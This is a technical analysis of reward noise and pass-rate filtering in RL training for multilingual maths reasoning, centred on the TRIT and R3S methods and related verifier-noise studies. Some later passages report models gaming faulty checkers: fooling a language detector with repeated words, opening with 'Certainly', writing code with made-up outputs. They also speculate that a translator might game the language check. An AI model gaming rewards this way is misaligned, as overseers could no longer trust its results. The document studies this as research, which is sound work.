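The threshold excludes more questions than it otherwise would because the training set contains only questions that the untrained model solved less than half the time. If those success rates carried over to training, a threshold of 2/3 would at first admit fewer than 700 of the 3,000 questions for each language. More would pass as the model improved, because TRIT reapplies the filter at each iteration.

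TRIT rewards a correct answer only if the model reasoned in the target language, so its filter also rejects questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned in the target language in 0.0% of its responses to MMATH's non-English problems. If a model did the same during filtering, it would get no rewards, and no question would pass a threshold above zero. TRIT starts with supervised training on a small set of cross-lingual reasoning examples, which gives the model enough of this skill for the filter to work.

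The translation reward is more lenient because it counts any correct answer, whatever language the reasoning is in. If the model drifts into English, the filter can therefore drop the question, but the drift doesn't cause a translation to be wrongly penalized.

### Which wrong penalties affect training

Under GRPO, a wrong penalty changes the model only if another translation of the same question earns a reward. Let f = (1 − p)⁶ be the chance that a faithful translation scores zero. Four equally faithful translations then receive unequal rewards, purely by luck, with probability

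1 − f⁴ − (1 − f)⁴

| Solver's success rate p | Faithful translations that score zero | Groups of four with unequal rewards by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1/3 | 8.8% | 31% |
| 1/6 | 33.5% | 79% |
| 1/9 | 49.3% | 87% |
| 1/50 | 88.6% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

As questions get harder, the false-negative rate rises steadily, but the share of groups affected by luck peaks at about p = 1/9 and then falls to zero.

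Unsolvable questions can still affect training slightly through the KL penalty. TRIT, like many GRPO systems, uses this penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty remains when all rewards in a group are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems, so training on them mostly kept the model from changing much and did not make it more capable.

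It therefore matters a lot whether a question is impossible for the solver or just very hard. The solver will usually fail all six attempts at a question with p = 1/50, making it look impossible, but luck produces unequal rewards in 38% of the question's groups.

If the solver's failures are pure chance, they affect all faithful translations equally often, so the errors that unequal rewards introduce into training tend to cancel out over many groups. Damaged translations score zero more often than faithful ones, and the effect of that difference accumulates.

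Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how strong the accumulating part is. In a large group, the gap between the average advantage of good outputs and that of bad ones is J/σ, where J is 1 minus the two error rates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that four translations in five are faithful and that damaged ones always score zero. The gap would be 2.5 for a solver that never failed on a faithful translation, 2.4 at p = 1/2, 2.1 at p = 1/3 and 1.3 at p = 1/6.

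So a question that the solver gets right only one time in six still pushes the translator in the right direction, about half as hard as a perfect reward would. Dropping the question removes that push along with the noise. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, as long as J is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. However, a training run stops after a limited number of updates, so slower learning can still lead to a lower final score.

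How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and flipped pass/fail test results with a probability of 10%. The final score was 0.884 without flips, 0.883 when each flip affected all the programs in a group, and 0.863 when flips affected programs one at a time.

Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and is 80% as strong. Flipping the rewards of single programs scrambles the ranking within a group, as does bad luck with individual translations. The comparison is only suggestive for TRIT, because Plesner and colleagues ran the single-program condition just twice, and their errors also turned failures into successes.

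Mistakes that the solver repeats are more worrying, because they don't cancel out. If it always misreads one Thai term, GRPO will teach the translator to avoid that term, even where it's correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that errors in real training data are often of this kind, because they depend on the question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model after replacing reference answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. Methods designed to correct for random noise did not help much.

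Wrong reference answers also reward bad solutions, so those losses can't be applied directly to TRIT's wrong penalties. *TinyV* (2025) is a closer comparison because it reduced the number of correct maths answers that a checker rejected. The trained models improved faster and ended up more accurate.

### The measured error rates

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to judge which translations were correct and counted how often correct ones had scored zero. This false-negative rate was 38.8% with no filter (θ = 0), 11.8% at θ = 1/6, 7.5% at 1/3 and 5.8% at 1/2. Most of the improvement comes from requiring a single correct answer. Raising θ from 1/3 to 1/2 lowers the rate by another 1.7 percentage points but rejects many questions that the solver gets right a third or half of the time.

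Much of the 38.8% false-negative rate may have done no harm. The untrained model never solved a third of the training questions. If the solver still failed on all of them, their translations would account for about 33 of the 38.8 points. The other questions would then have a false-negative rate of about 8%, close to what the formula gives for p = 1/3. In that case, the first step of the filter mainly removed penalties that couldn't change the model. But if many of the "never solved" questions had a small chance of success, the same step removed some of the noisiest groups in training.

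The false-negative rate can't show which of these happened because it counts both kinds of penalty the same way. It would be more useful to measure the share of groups in which a faithful translation scored zero while another translation earned a reward.

The rate at θ = 1/3 fell from 7.5% before training to 3.6% after. If all questions were equally hard, this would correspond to the solver's success rate rising from about 35% to 43%. The drop is encouraging because a better solver also lets harder questions through the filter, which would tend to raise the rate. It also means that the same threshold produces a less noisy reward late in training than at the start.

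The judge's own mistakes could account for much of the lowest rates. Suppose that 80 of 100 translations are faithful and 20 are damaged, that all the damaged ones score zero, and that the true false-negative rate is 1.6%. If the judge labels four damaged translations faithful, their deserved zeros count as wrong penalties, and the measured rate rises to about 6%. The small difference between 7.5% and 5.8% could therefore come partly from the judge's mistakes. The fall from 38.8% is too large to explain this way, unless the judge behaved very differently on the questions the filter removed.

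### Accuracy with and without the filter

Accuracy was highest at a moderate threshold. Qwen3-1.7B scored 41.6% on MMATH with no filter, 44.5% at θ = 1/3 and 40.2% at θ = 2/3.

These gaps of 2.9 and 4.3 points are larger than TRIT's lead over external translations, but the benchmark is still small for measuring them. Luo and colleagues average four attempts at each MMATH problem. With four attempts per problem, random variation in the answers would give the difference between two models a standard error of roughly one point. Random variation in training adds to this. In the programming experiments of Plesner and colleagues, four runs with identical, error-free rewards had final scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Performance therefore probably does peak at a threshold somewhere between no filter and 2/3, but the results don't locate the peak precisely.

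Without a filter, the model scored 41.6%, almost the same as the 41.8% it scored when translation rewards were left out of the updates. Wrong penalties therefore seem to cancel the whole benefit of translation training when questions are not filtered.

That may be true, but the two runs differ in more than one way. The run without translation training still used the filter to decide which questions the model translated and practised solving. The unfiltered run included questions that the solver could rarely or never answer, so its lower score could be due to worse translation rewards, less useful reasoning practice, or both.

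Separating these explanations would take a fourth run, with neither the filter nor translation training. If it also scored about 41.6%, unfiltered translation rewards would have no net benefit. If it scored 39%, they would add more than two points despite their errors, and the filter's advantage would come largely from better reasoning practice. The second result would fit the prediction that random errors weaken a reward but don't make it useless.

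### Filtering by English reasoning alone

Liu and colleagues also tried a filter that tests whether the model can solve the question while reasoning in English. With this filter, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, and the false-negative rate rose from 7.5% to 13.5% in their table, or 13.8% in their text.

The higher error rate is expected, because the English filter tests only whether the model can solve a question in English, while the reward also depends on whether it can do the mathematics in Korean. Suppose the model solves a question 80% of the time when it reasons in English, but only one time in six when it reasons in Korean. The English filter admits this question more than 99% of the time, and TRIT's usual filter admits it only 26% of the time. Once the question is admitted, the solver must work in Korean, and a third of the faithful translations score zero.

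Using the English filter changes the noise in a different way from raising or lowering θ. Qwen3-1.7B is generally better at reasoning in English, so the English filter probably admits more questions. Accuracy fell anyway, which suggests that the quality of the reward matters as well as the number of questions.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra questions are harder for the model to solve in the target language and may be poor practice for reasoning. If the English variant also trained on its English attempts instead of target-language ones, the model would have had less practice in the skill that MMATH measures. The 2.4-point difference is only about twice a rough estimate of the standard error due to chance variation in the answers.

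### Does lost diversity explain the fall at high thresholds?

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score at θ = 2/3 to reduced diversity in the training data. The project's NJUNLP code page describes the best threshold as a balance between noise reduction and "data retention", which refers to the number of questions kept. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quantity.

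A higher threshold leaves fewer, easier questions and may reduce their range of subjects and wording. Each of these effects could separately lower accuracy. Fewer questions mean less practice, because each question that passes can lead to 28 further outputs.

Easier questions may teach the translator less, even if there are plenty of them. If one translation in five is damaged and the solver makes no mistakes, 59% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded translations. If simple wording reduces the damage to one translation in twenty, the figure drops to 19%. The rewards would be almost free of errors, but in most groups every translation would get the same reward.

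A strict filter could also hurt by narrowing the range of subjects. If geometry questions tend to be harder for the solver, the filter would remove many of them, and the translator would get little practice with words such as "parallelogram". The word "diversity" suggests this kind of loss, and counting the subjects and terms in the questions that pass each threshold would be enough to check for it.

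The filter may also have lowered the score without affecting translation. When a question fails the filter, Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm also drops it from cross-lingual reasoning training and discards the solver's six attempts, even if one of them was correct. In the prose, they say only that the filter decides which questions go on to the translation stage, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm.

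If the printed version is accurate, the filter discards some of the most informative reasoning examples. For a question with one correct answer and five valid wrong ones, GRPO would give the correct answer an advantage of +2.24, strongly reinforcing a rare success on a hard problem, but a threshold of θ = 1/3 removes the whole group. At θ = 2/3, the filter also removes a question with three correct answers out of six, although an even split gives GRPO plenty to compare.

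The scores give some support to this explanation. If a strict threshold harmed only translation training, it should at worst remove the benefit of that training and leave the model near 41.8%. At θ = 2/3, the model scored 40.2%. The further drop of 1.6 points could be chance, but one would expect it if the model had also lost useful reasoning practice.

None of the runs changed the threshold while holding the number of questions fixed. A further run could do this by keeping θ at 1/3 and randomly discarding questions until as many remained as pass at 2/3. If accuracy fell to about 40%, the number of questions would be enough to explain the result, without appealing to their difficulty or variety.

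The opposite test, replacing the questions that a strict filter removes, is also feasible because the DAPO collection holds about 17,000 questions and TRIT used 3,000 for each language. If accuracy stayed low after the replacement, the cause would more likely be that the questions were too easy or too alike. Comparing two sets of equal size and difficulty, one drawn from many subjects and one from few, would then isolate the effect of diversity. A further run could apply the filter only to translation training and keep every question for reasoning practice.

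Until someone runs these tests, 1/3 is known to be the best threshold only for one model and one set of questions. A stronger solver would pass more questions at the same θ and make fewer mistakes on their translations, so it might do well with a higher threshold. A harder set of questions might need a lower one. Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with R3S and again found a peak at 1/3, but they used Qwen3-1.7B both times.

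## R3S: checking translations in English and filtering on English solvability

TRIT can penalise a faithful Korean translation because the model is bad at mathematics in Korean. In the revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues removed this source of error by having the model solve each translation in English. They changed the filter to match, so it tests whether the model can solve the original question in English.

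### What changed from TRIT

With Korean as the target language, R3S works as follows:

1. The model answers the English question six times, reasoning in English. These attempts go into training whether or not the question passes the filter.
2. If the share of correct attempts reaches the threshold θ, the model writes four Korean translations.
3. The model reads each valid translation and attempts it six times, again reasoning in English. One correct answer earns the translation a reward of 1.
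4. The model practises solving Korean questions in Korean. If every attempt at a question fails, the model gets a hint in English and tries again.

R3S therefore keeps the rare correct answers to hard questions that TRIT's printed algorithm discards. A question that the model solves once in six attempts is too unreliable for scoring translations, but GRPO can still reinforce the one correct answer.

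When every Korean attempt at a question fails, GRPO has no correct answer to compare the others with, so that question is also wasted. Hints made 70 to 80% of these questions usable. They would do harm in step 3, where a hint could supply a condition missing from the translation and lead to a damaged translation being rewarded.

### Matching the filter to the reward

Filtering questions on English solvability made TRIT's rewards noisier and lowered its accuracy. The same kind of filter works well in R3S because the reward there depends on the ability the filter tests.

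The model solves the earlier question 80% of the time in English but only one time in six in Korean. Once the question passes the English filter, a third of its faithful translations score zero under TRIT. Under R3S, the solver works in English, so if it understands the Korean text, the probability that it fails six times in a row is 0.2⁶, or less than one in ten thousand.

TRIT's filter would be just as badly matched to R3S. It would reject this question about three times in four because the model reasons poorly in Korean, even though the R3S reward for translations of the question would have almost no noise.

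The measured rates fit this explanation. With an English filter at a threshold of 1/3, R3S wrongly penalised 5.2% of faithful translations, compared with about 13.5% for TRIT. The systems differ in other ways, but the change of reasoning language is the obvious cause of the gap.

The match isn't perfect, because the filter doesn't test whether the solver can read Korean. If the solver misreads a Korean geometry term every time, all six attempts will fail even if it solves the English original easily. The flight system that handled "nonstop" but failed on "direct" had the same problem. Raising θ can't remove these penalties, since those questions may have perfect English pass rates.

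Solving in English may also make the reward too lenient towards untranslated English words. If the translator leaves "parallelogram" in English in a Korean sentence, the word won't hinder the solver, though it might hinder a Korean pupil. R3S checks the language of each translation, but a check on the whole text could miss a single foreign word.

### Error rates at each threshold

Liu and colleagues compared the rewards with separate judgements of translation quality, and this time reported both wrong rewards and wrong penalties. The last column gives the reward gap J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

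| Threshold θ | False negatives | False positives | Reward gap J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 31.3% | 5.3% | 0.634 |
| 1/6 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.876 |
| 1/3 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.926 |
| 1/2 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.942 |

As in TRIT, most of the improvement comes from requiring at least one correct answer. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2 spares only another 1.4 faithful translations in every hundred.

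As in TRIT, the untrained model had never solved the hardest third of the training questions. If it still failed on every translation of those questions, and they had a proportional share of the faithful translations, they alone would produce an unfiltered false-negative rate of 33.3%. The actual rate was 31.3%, so the solver probably solved some of these questions, making their rewards noisy instead of uniformly zero.

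The values of J hold only if the false-positive rate is a share of damaged translations and the false-negative rate is a share of faithful ones. There is reason to doubt this for false positives. R3S gives the solver six chances, so if only 5.3% of damaged translations earned a reward, the solver would be succeeding on less than 1% of its attempts at them. That seems too low, because Thellmann and colleagues found that models still answered most questions correctly after ordinary translation errors.

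The fall from 5.3% to 2.0% is also odd on this reading. A solver should be better at guessing what a damaged question meant when the question is easy, so a stricter filter should raise the rate. The fall makes sense if the percentages are instead shares of all translations, because easier questions are probably easier to translate, so there are fewer damaged versions to reward by mistake. Alternatively, "damaged" may cover only severe errors.

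The choice of denominator changes J considerably. If one translation in five is damaged and the 5.3% is a share of all translations, the rate among damaged ones is 26.5% and J without a filter is 0.42. With the filter at θ = 1/3, the rate is 11% and J is 0.84. On this reading, the filter helps more than the table suggests, but the reward that remains is less reliable.

### Checking the sweep against the ablation

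Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy was 44.1% with no filter, 46.6% at θ = 1/6, 47.4% at 1/3 and 45.3% at 1/2. Taken at face value, these results credit the filter with a gain of 3.3 points. The ablation, in which Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method, gives a smaller figure:

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| **Filter at θ = 1/3** | 45.8% | 47.4% |

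The unfiltered score in the sweep is the same as the score of the run with neither filter nor hints, so the sweep's filtered runs appear to have had hints while its unfiltered run did not. When only the filter changes, it adds 0.9 points with hints and 1.7 without. Hints add more, 1.6 points with the filter and 2.4 without.

The matching scores could be a coincidence, but then two runs with hints and no filter would have scored 44.1% and 46.5%, so chance alone could produce a difference of 2.4 points. A gain of 3.3 points might then be due to chance too.

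Accuracy is 46.5% with no filter, 46.6% with a threshold of 1/6, 47.4% with 1/3 and 45.3% with 1/2. The 1/6 filter cuts false negatives by 22 percentage points compared with no filter, but raises accuracy by only 0.1 points. Going from 1/3 to 1/2, the strictest threshold, makes the reward slightly cleaner but lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, to below the unfiltered score.

These differences are small compared with the 1.3-point standard deviation between identical runs in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments. The filter's gain is positive both with and without hints, which is slight evidence that it helps, but a gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance.

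TRIT's strict filter may have hurt by removing reasoning practice. R3S also shows a drop with a strict filter, at θ = 1/2, but it trains on English attempts at every question, so lost English practice can't explain the drop. A strict filter still leaves fewer questions to translate, and so less practice with mathematical Korean. As with TRIT, it is unclear whether the harm comes from the number of missing questions or from their difficulty and variety.

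### One correct attempt or the share of correct attempts

R3S gives a translation the same reward whether the solver succeeds once or six times. Liu and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of correct attempts, which gave an accuracy of 46.8% instead of 47.4%.

A graded reward can catch errors that the binary one misses. In the earlier parallelogram example, the solver succeeded in four of six attempts with the first precise translation, three with the second, one with the "quadrilateral" version and none with the fourth translation. The binary rule reinforced the first three equally. The graded rewards are 0.67, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, which give advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so GRPO now discourages the "quadrilateral" version.

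But the graded scheme gives the first precise translation twice the reward of the second, and that difference may be due to luck. If the solver has a 50% chance on each attempt, two equally faithful translations earn different graded rewards 77% of the time and different binary rewards only 3% of the time. In a group of four equally faithful translations, at least two graded rewards differ in 98% of cases, compared with 6% for binary rewards. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, so even a small chance difference produces a full-sized update.

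The comparison of MATH500 translations also supports the binary rule. The judge agreed with the solver in 76% of pairs where only one translation had zero accuracy, but in only 64% of pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 0.2. The difference between no success and some success is a better indicator of translation quality than the difference between three successes and four.

A binary reward also weakens the incentive to cheat. A faithful translation of a suitable question already earns a reward of 1 almost every time, so working the answer into the Korean text would raise the translator's reward very little. With a graded reward, doing so could double the score of a question that the solver normally gets right half the time.

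A gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that any of this affected the final result. The graded reward did surprisingly well, given how much chance variation it adds. One explanation is that lucky and unlucky scores cancel out over many groups while the effect of real differences in quality builds up.

### Growth of the eligible pool

As the model improves during training, more questions reach the threshold, so the filter excludes fewer. Liu and colleagues report that the eligible share rose from about 59% to 85% in one case and from 48% to 90% in another.

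Some of the newly eligible questions must be ones the model could not solve at first. If a third of the questions start with a pass rate of zero, the eligible share can't exceed 67% unless some of them become eligible. At least 55% of them must do so for the share to reach 85%, and at least 70% for it to reach 90%. The loss of coverage at θ = 1/3 is therefore partly temporary, and the translator trains on many of the harder questions later, when the solver is better able to score them.

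Training on every English question probably speeds this up. A question with one correct attempt in six fails the filter, but GRPO still reinforces that attempt, so the model may succeed twice next time. If the model never solves a question, it must first learn something useful from other questions.

Part of the growth could be memorisation. The model sees the same questions repeatedly, and rewarding correct answers may teach it some of those answers. A memorised question passes the filter easily but is useless for checking translations. The solver might recognise the parallelogram problem from its coordinates and answer 17 whatever the Korean text says about the figure. Memorisation would increase false positives late in training, so error rates measured at the start can't rule it out. Testing the solver on new questions of similar difficulty would show how much of the growth comes from better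 reasoning.

### When noise only slows learning

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the remaining errors matter. Other researchers have studied this by adding errors to a reliable reward, or by using an unreliable one, and observing what the model learns. Their results depend mainly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors only slow learning when J is above zero, with training needing roughly 1/J times as many updates. With the table's values, that is 1.58 times as many without a filter and 1.08 times as many at θ = 1/3.

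In their programming experiments, a model that started at 12.8% reached 20.8% after two passes through the data with correct rewards. With J at 0.7 it reached 18.6%, about three-quarters of the full gain. With J at 0.3 it reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Most R3S errors are false negatives, the less damaging kind, if the table's percentages mean what they seem to.

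These results suggest that the filter should have a modest effect. Translation training added 2.7 points in TRIT. If noise took away a quarter of that amount, filtering would recover about 0.7 points, which is close to the 0.9-point difference between the R3S runs with hints. Both numbers are uncertain, so the agreement is encouraging at most.

Average values of J can also exaggerate a filter's benefit. Suppose 30% of questions are unsolvable, with J = 0, and J is 0.9 on the rest. The average is 0.63, almost exactly the unfiltered value in the table. Removing the unsolvable questions raises the average to 0.9, but the translator learns nothing more, because those questions never produced unequal rewards.

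Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found similar clustering in ordinary maths training. Xin sampled about 25,000 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored them with rule-based answer checkers. Checker errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, and about 65% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 9 or 10% if all questions had been equally hard. Shared difficulty may account for much of the clustering, as Xin notes, and it almost certainly does in R3S, because all four translations of a question fail when the question is too hard for the solver.

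Errors are also concentrated on hard questions when the checker is a language model. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so an average error rate would not have described either group.

Models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. When Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups of rewards at random, average performance fell by up to about one point at rates up to 20%, by about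 two points at 30%, and substantially at 40% and above.

With a KL penalty, such as TRIT's, random noise in the reward can also leave the model permanently worse. Rad and colleagues show that the model settles where the reward's push balances the penalty's pull back towards the reference model. Noise weakens the reward's push, so the model settles at a lower level of performance, and more training won't close the gap. TRIT's penalty coefficient is only 0.001, so the effect is probably small.

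### When noise misdirects learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that follow a pattern. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and added specific faults to the checker.

Rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the models switched to a format that the checker accepted. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model kept using English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector, langdetect, misidentify the language.

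TRIT uses langdetect to check the language of its reasoning, so the OLMo result points to a risk for R3S if R3S uses a similar check. A translator trained to produce text that the solver understands might learn to pass the language check with text that is still largely English. The reported results don't suggest that this happened, but even if such translations were rare at first, they could become more common during training.

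Rewarding incorrect responses harmed training more than penalizing correct ones. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "python", the model began writing code with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. These percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiment.

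The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, so rewarding them still provided some useful training. Responses that mentioned "python" tended to be wrong. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to responses containing the trigger. Frequent triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

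By this account, wrong rewards in translation are most worrying when they reinforce habits that are already common. Leaving technical terms in English is plausibly one such habit. It often occurs in otherwise accurate translations and makes the solver's task easier, so training could stall at translations that are easy for the model but awkward for a Korean reader. Writing the answer into the question is probably rare at the start of training, and it gains little when a faithful translation would earn the reward anyway.

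The overall error rate doesn't capture these differences. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors in only one direction, it gave fewer wrong rewards at first, but the final results were worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Zhu and Kang trained a model on wrong reference answers that its own base model had produced. The model received 149% more reward on average than when trained on correct answers, because it already tended to make the mistakes that now earned rewards. It became more confident, tried fewer alternatives and wrote shorter solutions.

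R3S is open to a version of this problem because the same model writes and reads the translations. If the model treats a Korean word for "trapezium" as meaning "parallelogram", it will use that word for "parallelogram" when translating and read it the same way when solving. It will still answer 17, and the translation will be rewarded. No threshold on English pass rates can catch this error, because the model can solve the question in English.

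External evaluations suggest that such mistakes did not dominate. A judge preferred the R3S-trained model's translations in 56.3% of comparisons and the baseline's in 15.6%, and the average COMET score rose from 82.1 to 84.7. But these are averages, and a model can translate better overall while becoming more likely to use a few wrong terms.

Using a different model as the solver would expose misunderstandings peculiar to the first model, provided the second model reads the target language well. A weak solver could do more harm than good. Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass them. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. However, they ran each version only once, and the solver in R3S has less room for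 error because its answers are checked against known ones.

Correcting the rewards mathematically is an alternative to dropping questions. If the false-negative rate is known, each training update can be adjusted to compensate. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction, by Cai and colleagues (2025), raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. But Zhu and Kang gave the same correction the true error rates for their wrong reference answers and found no consistent benefit. An average rate doesn't identify which questions have bad rewards. R3S could use each question's English pass rate as a rough guide, and give doubtful questions less weight instead of excluding them. However, the pass rate doesn't measure whether the model misunderstands words in Korean.

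Occasional use of a reliable judge is more promising for those cases. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every other step. A translation judge could likewise check a sample of R3S translations, which would take much less work than judging them all, though such a judge is far from perfect.

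## Filtering questions by pass rate in ordinary reasoning training

Researchers also filter questions by pass rate when they train a model only to solve problems, without translation. In that setting, GRPO compares several attempts at one question, each scored directly, so a low score on a hard question reflects a failure at the skill being trained. The reasons for filtering are therefore different, but some of these experiments separate the effects of difficulty, quantity and variety, which the TRIT and R3S threshold sweeps could not do.

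### The variance of a pass-or-fail reward

Even without a filter, GRPO ignores questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong. For a question with pass rate p and G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group, as Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, write it, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The strength of the learning signal depends on the variance of the reward. The reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean of r² is also p. The variance is therefore

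Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The last form shows that the variance peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2 and falls to zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that are correct. The total push towards correct attempts is therefore p(1 − p), which is the variance of the reward. Wrong attempts make up a share 1 − p and each has an advantage of −p, so the push away from them is equally large. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which changes the push to √(p(1 − p)). This also peaks at p = 0.5 but falls more slowly on either side. At p = 0.1, the push is 36% of its maximum without the division and 60% with it.

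*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that sampling answers to a question with pass rate p until there is both a right and a wrong one takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average.

| Pass rate p | Variance | Chance that 16 attempts are mixed | Average attempts until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 99% | 4.3 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 81% | 10 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 15% | 100 |

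*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument for p = 1/2. It states that the best model training could reach under a KL penalty of weight β diverges from the starting model by at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The inequality fails as stated, since at p = 1/2 and β = 1 the divergence is 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The expression is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty of β = 0.01, the divergence is about 49 at p = 1/2 and 88 at p = 1/10, because a model that fails more often has to change more. So the variance, p(1 − p), measures how strongly a question pushes the model now, not how much the model could still learn from it.

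### DAPO's dynamic sampling

*DAPO*, the source of TRIT's training questions, also introduced a filter called dynamic sampling. The model attempts each question 16 times. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the system leaves the question out of the current batch and draws others until it has 512 questions with both right and wrong attempts. A rejected question can return later.

DAPO has no KL penalty, so the rejected groups would not have changed the model. Replacing them helps because it keeps the batch full. As the model improves, it solves more questions on every attempt, so without replacement each update would depend on fewer and fewer questions.

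Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. This was the last and largest of five improvements to a GRPO system that started at 30%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the gain might have been different if the researchers had added dynamic sampling first. They found that the extra sampling did not significantly lengthen training, because the model needed fewer updates.

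*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less favourable results for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which runs with dynamic sampling improved less than runs without it. Dynamic sampling also required considerably more compute per step.

### Setting lower and upper limits

Dynamic sampling removes only questions with pass rates of 0 or 1. Bae and colleagues tested stricter limits on Qwen2.5-3B, which they had first fine-tuned on 1,100 worked solutions. At each training step, the model attempted each question 16 times, and the filter drew questions until 16 had pass rates within the limits. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

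| What the filter removes | Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 26.3% |
| Both ends | Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| Both ends | 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| Both ends | 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Both ends | 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Both ends | 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Hard questions only | Above 0 | 24.9% |
| Hard questions only | Above 0.2 | 25.9% |
| Hard questions only | Above 0.4 | 23.8% |
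| Easy questions only | Below 1 | 24.2% |
| Easy questions only | Below 0.8 | 24.8% |
| Easy questions only | Below 0.6 | 25.8% |

All five two-sided filters beat plain GRPO, and all six one-sided filters did worse. These results suggest that removing only hard questions, as a solvability filter does, is a poor choice for ordinary training.

The one-sided results are hard to explain, though. Removing only never-solved questions lowered the score by 1.4 points and removing only always-solved ones lowered it by 2.1, yet removing both raised it. GRPO can't learn which answers are better from either kind of question, because the answers are all wrong or all right. Training also rewarded format and language, so these questions may have provided some other signal, but chance seems a more likely explanation. The 27.3% average also looks like a misprint, since the five scores it summarizes average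 28.1%.

With chance differences of this size, the experiment can't distinguish between limits of 0.2 to 0.8 and stricter ones. A check on Qwen2.5-7B supports the general pattern. Plain GRPO scored 39.6%, removing only the extremes gave 39.9%, and limits of 0.3 to 0.7 gave 41.8%.

Strict limits also mean that the model must attempt more questions to fill each batch. With limits of 0.4 to 0.6, the 3B model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in under half the updates, but it had to attempt so many more questions that training took longer overall.

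### Hard questions against easy ones

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) studied which tenth of a training set to use. They ranked the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by the starting model's pass rate. They then trained on the easiest, middle, hardest or a randomly chosen tenth, using the same number of updates each time. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

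| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
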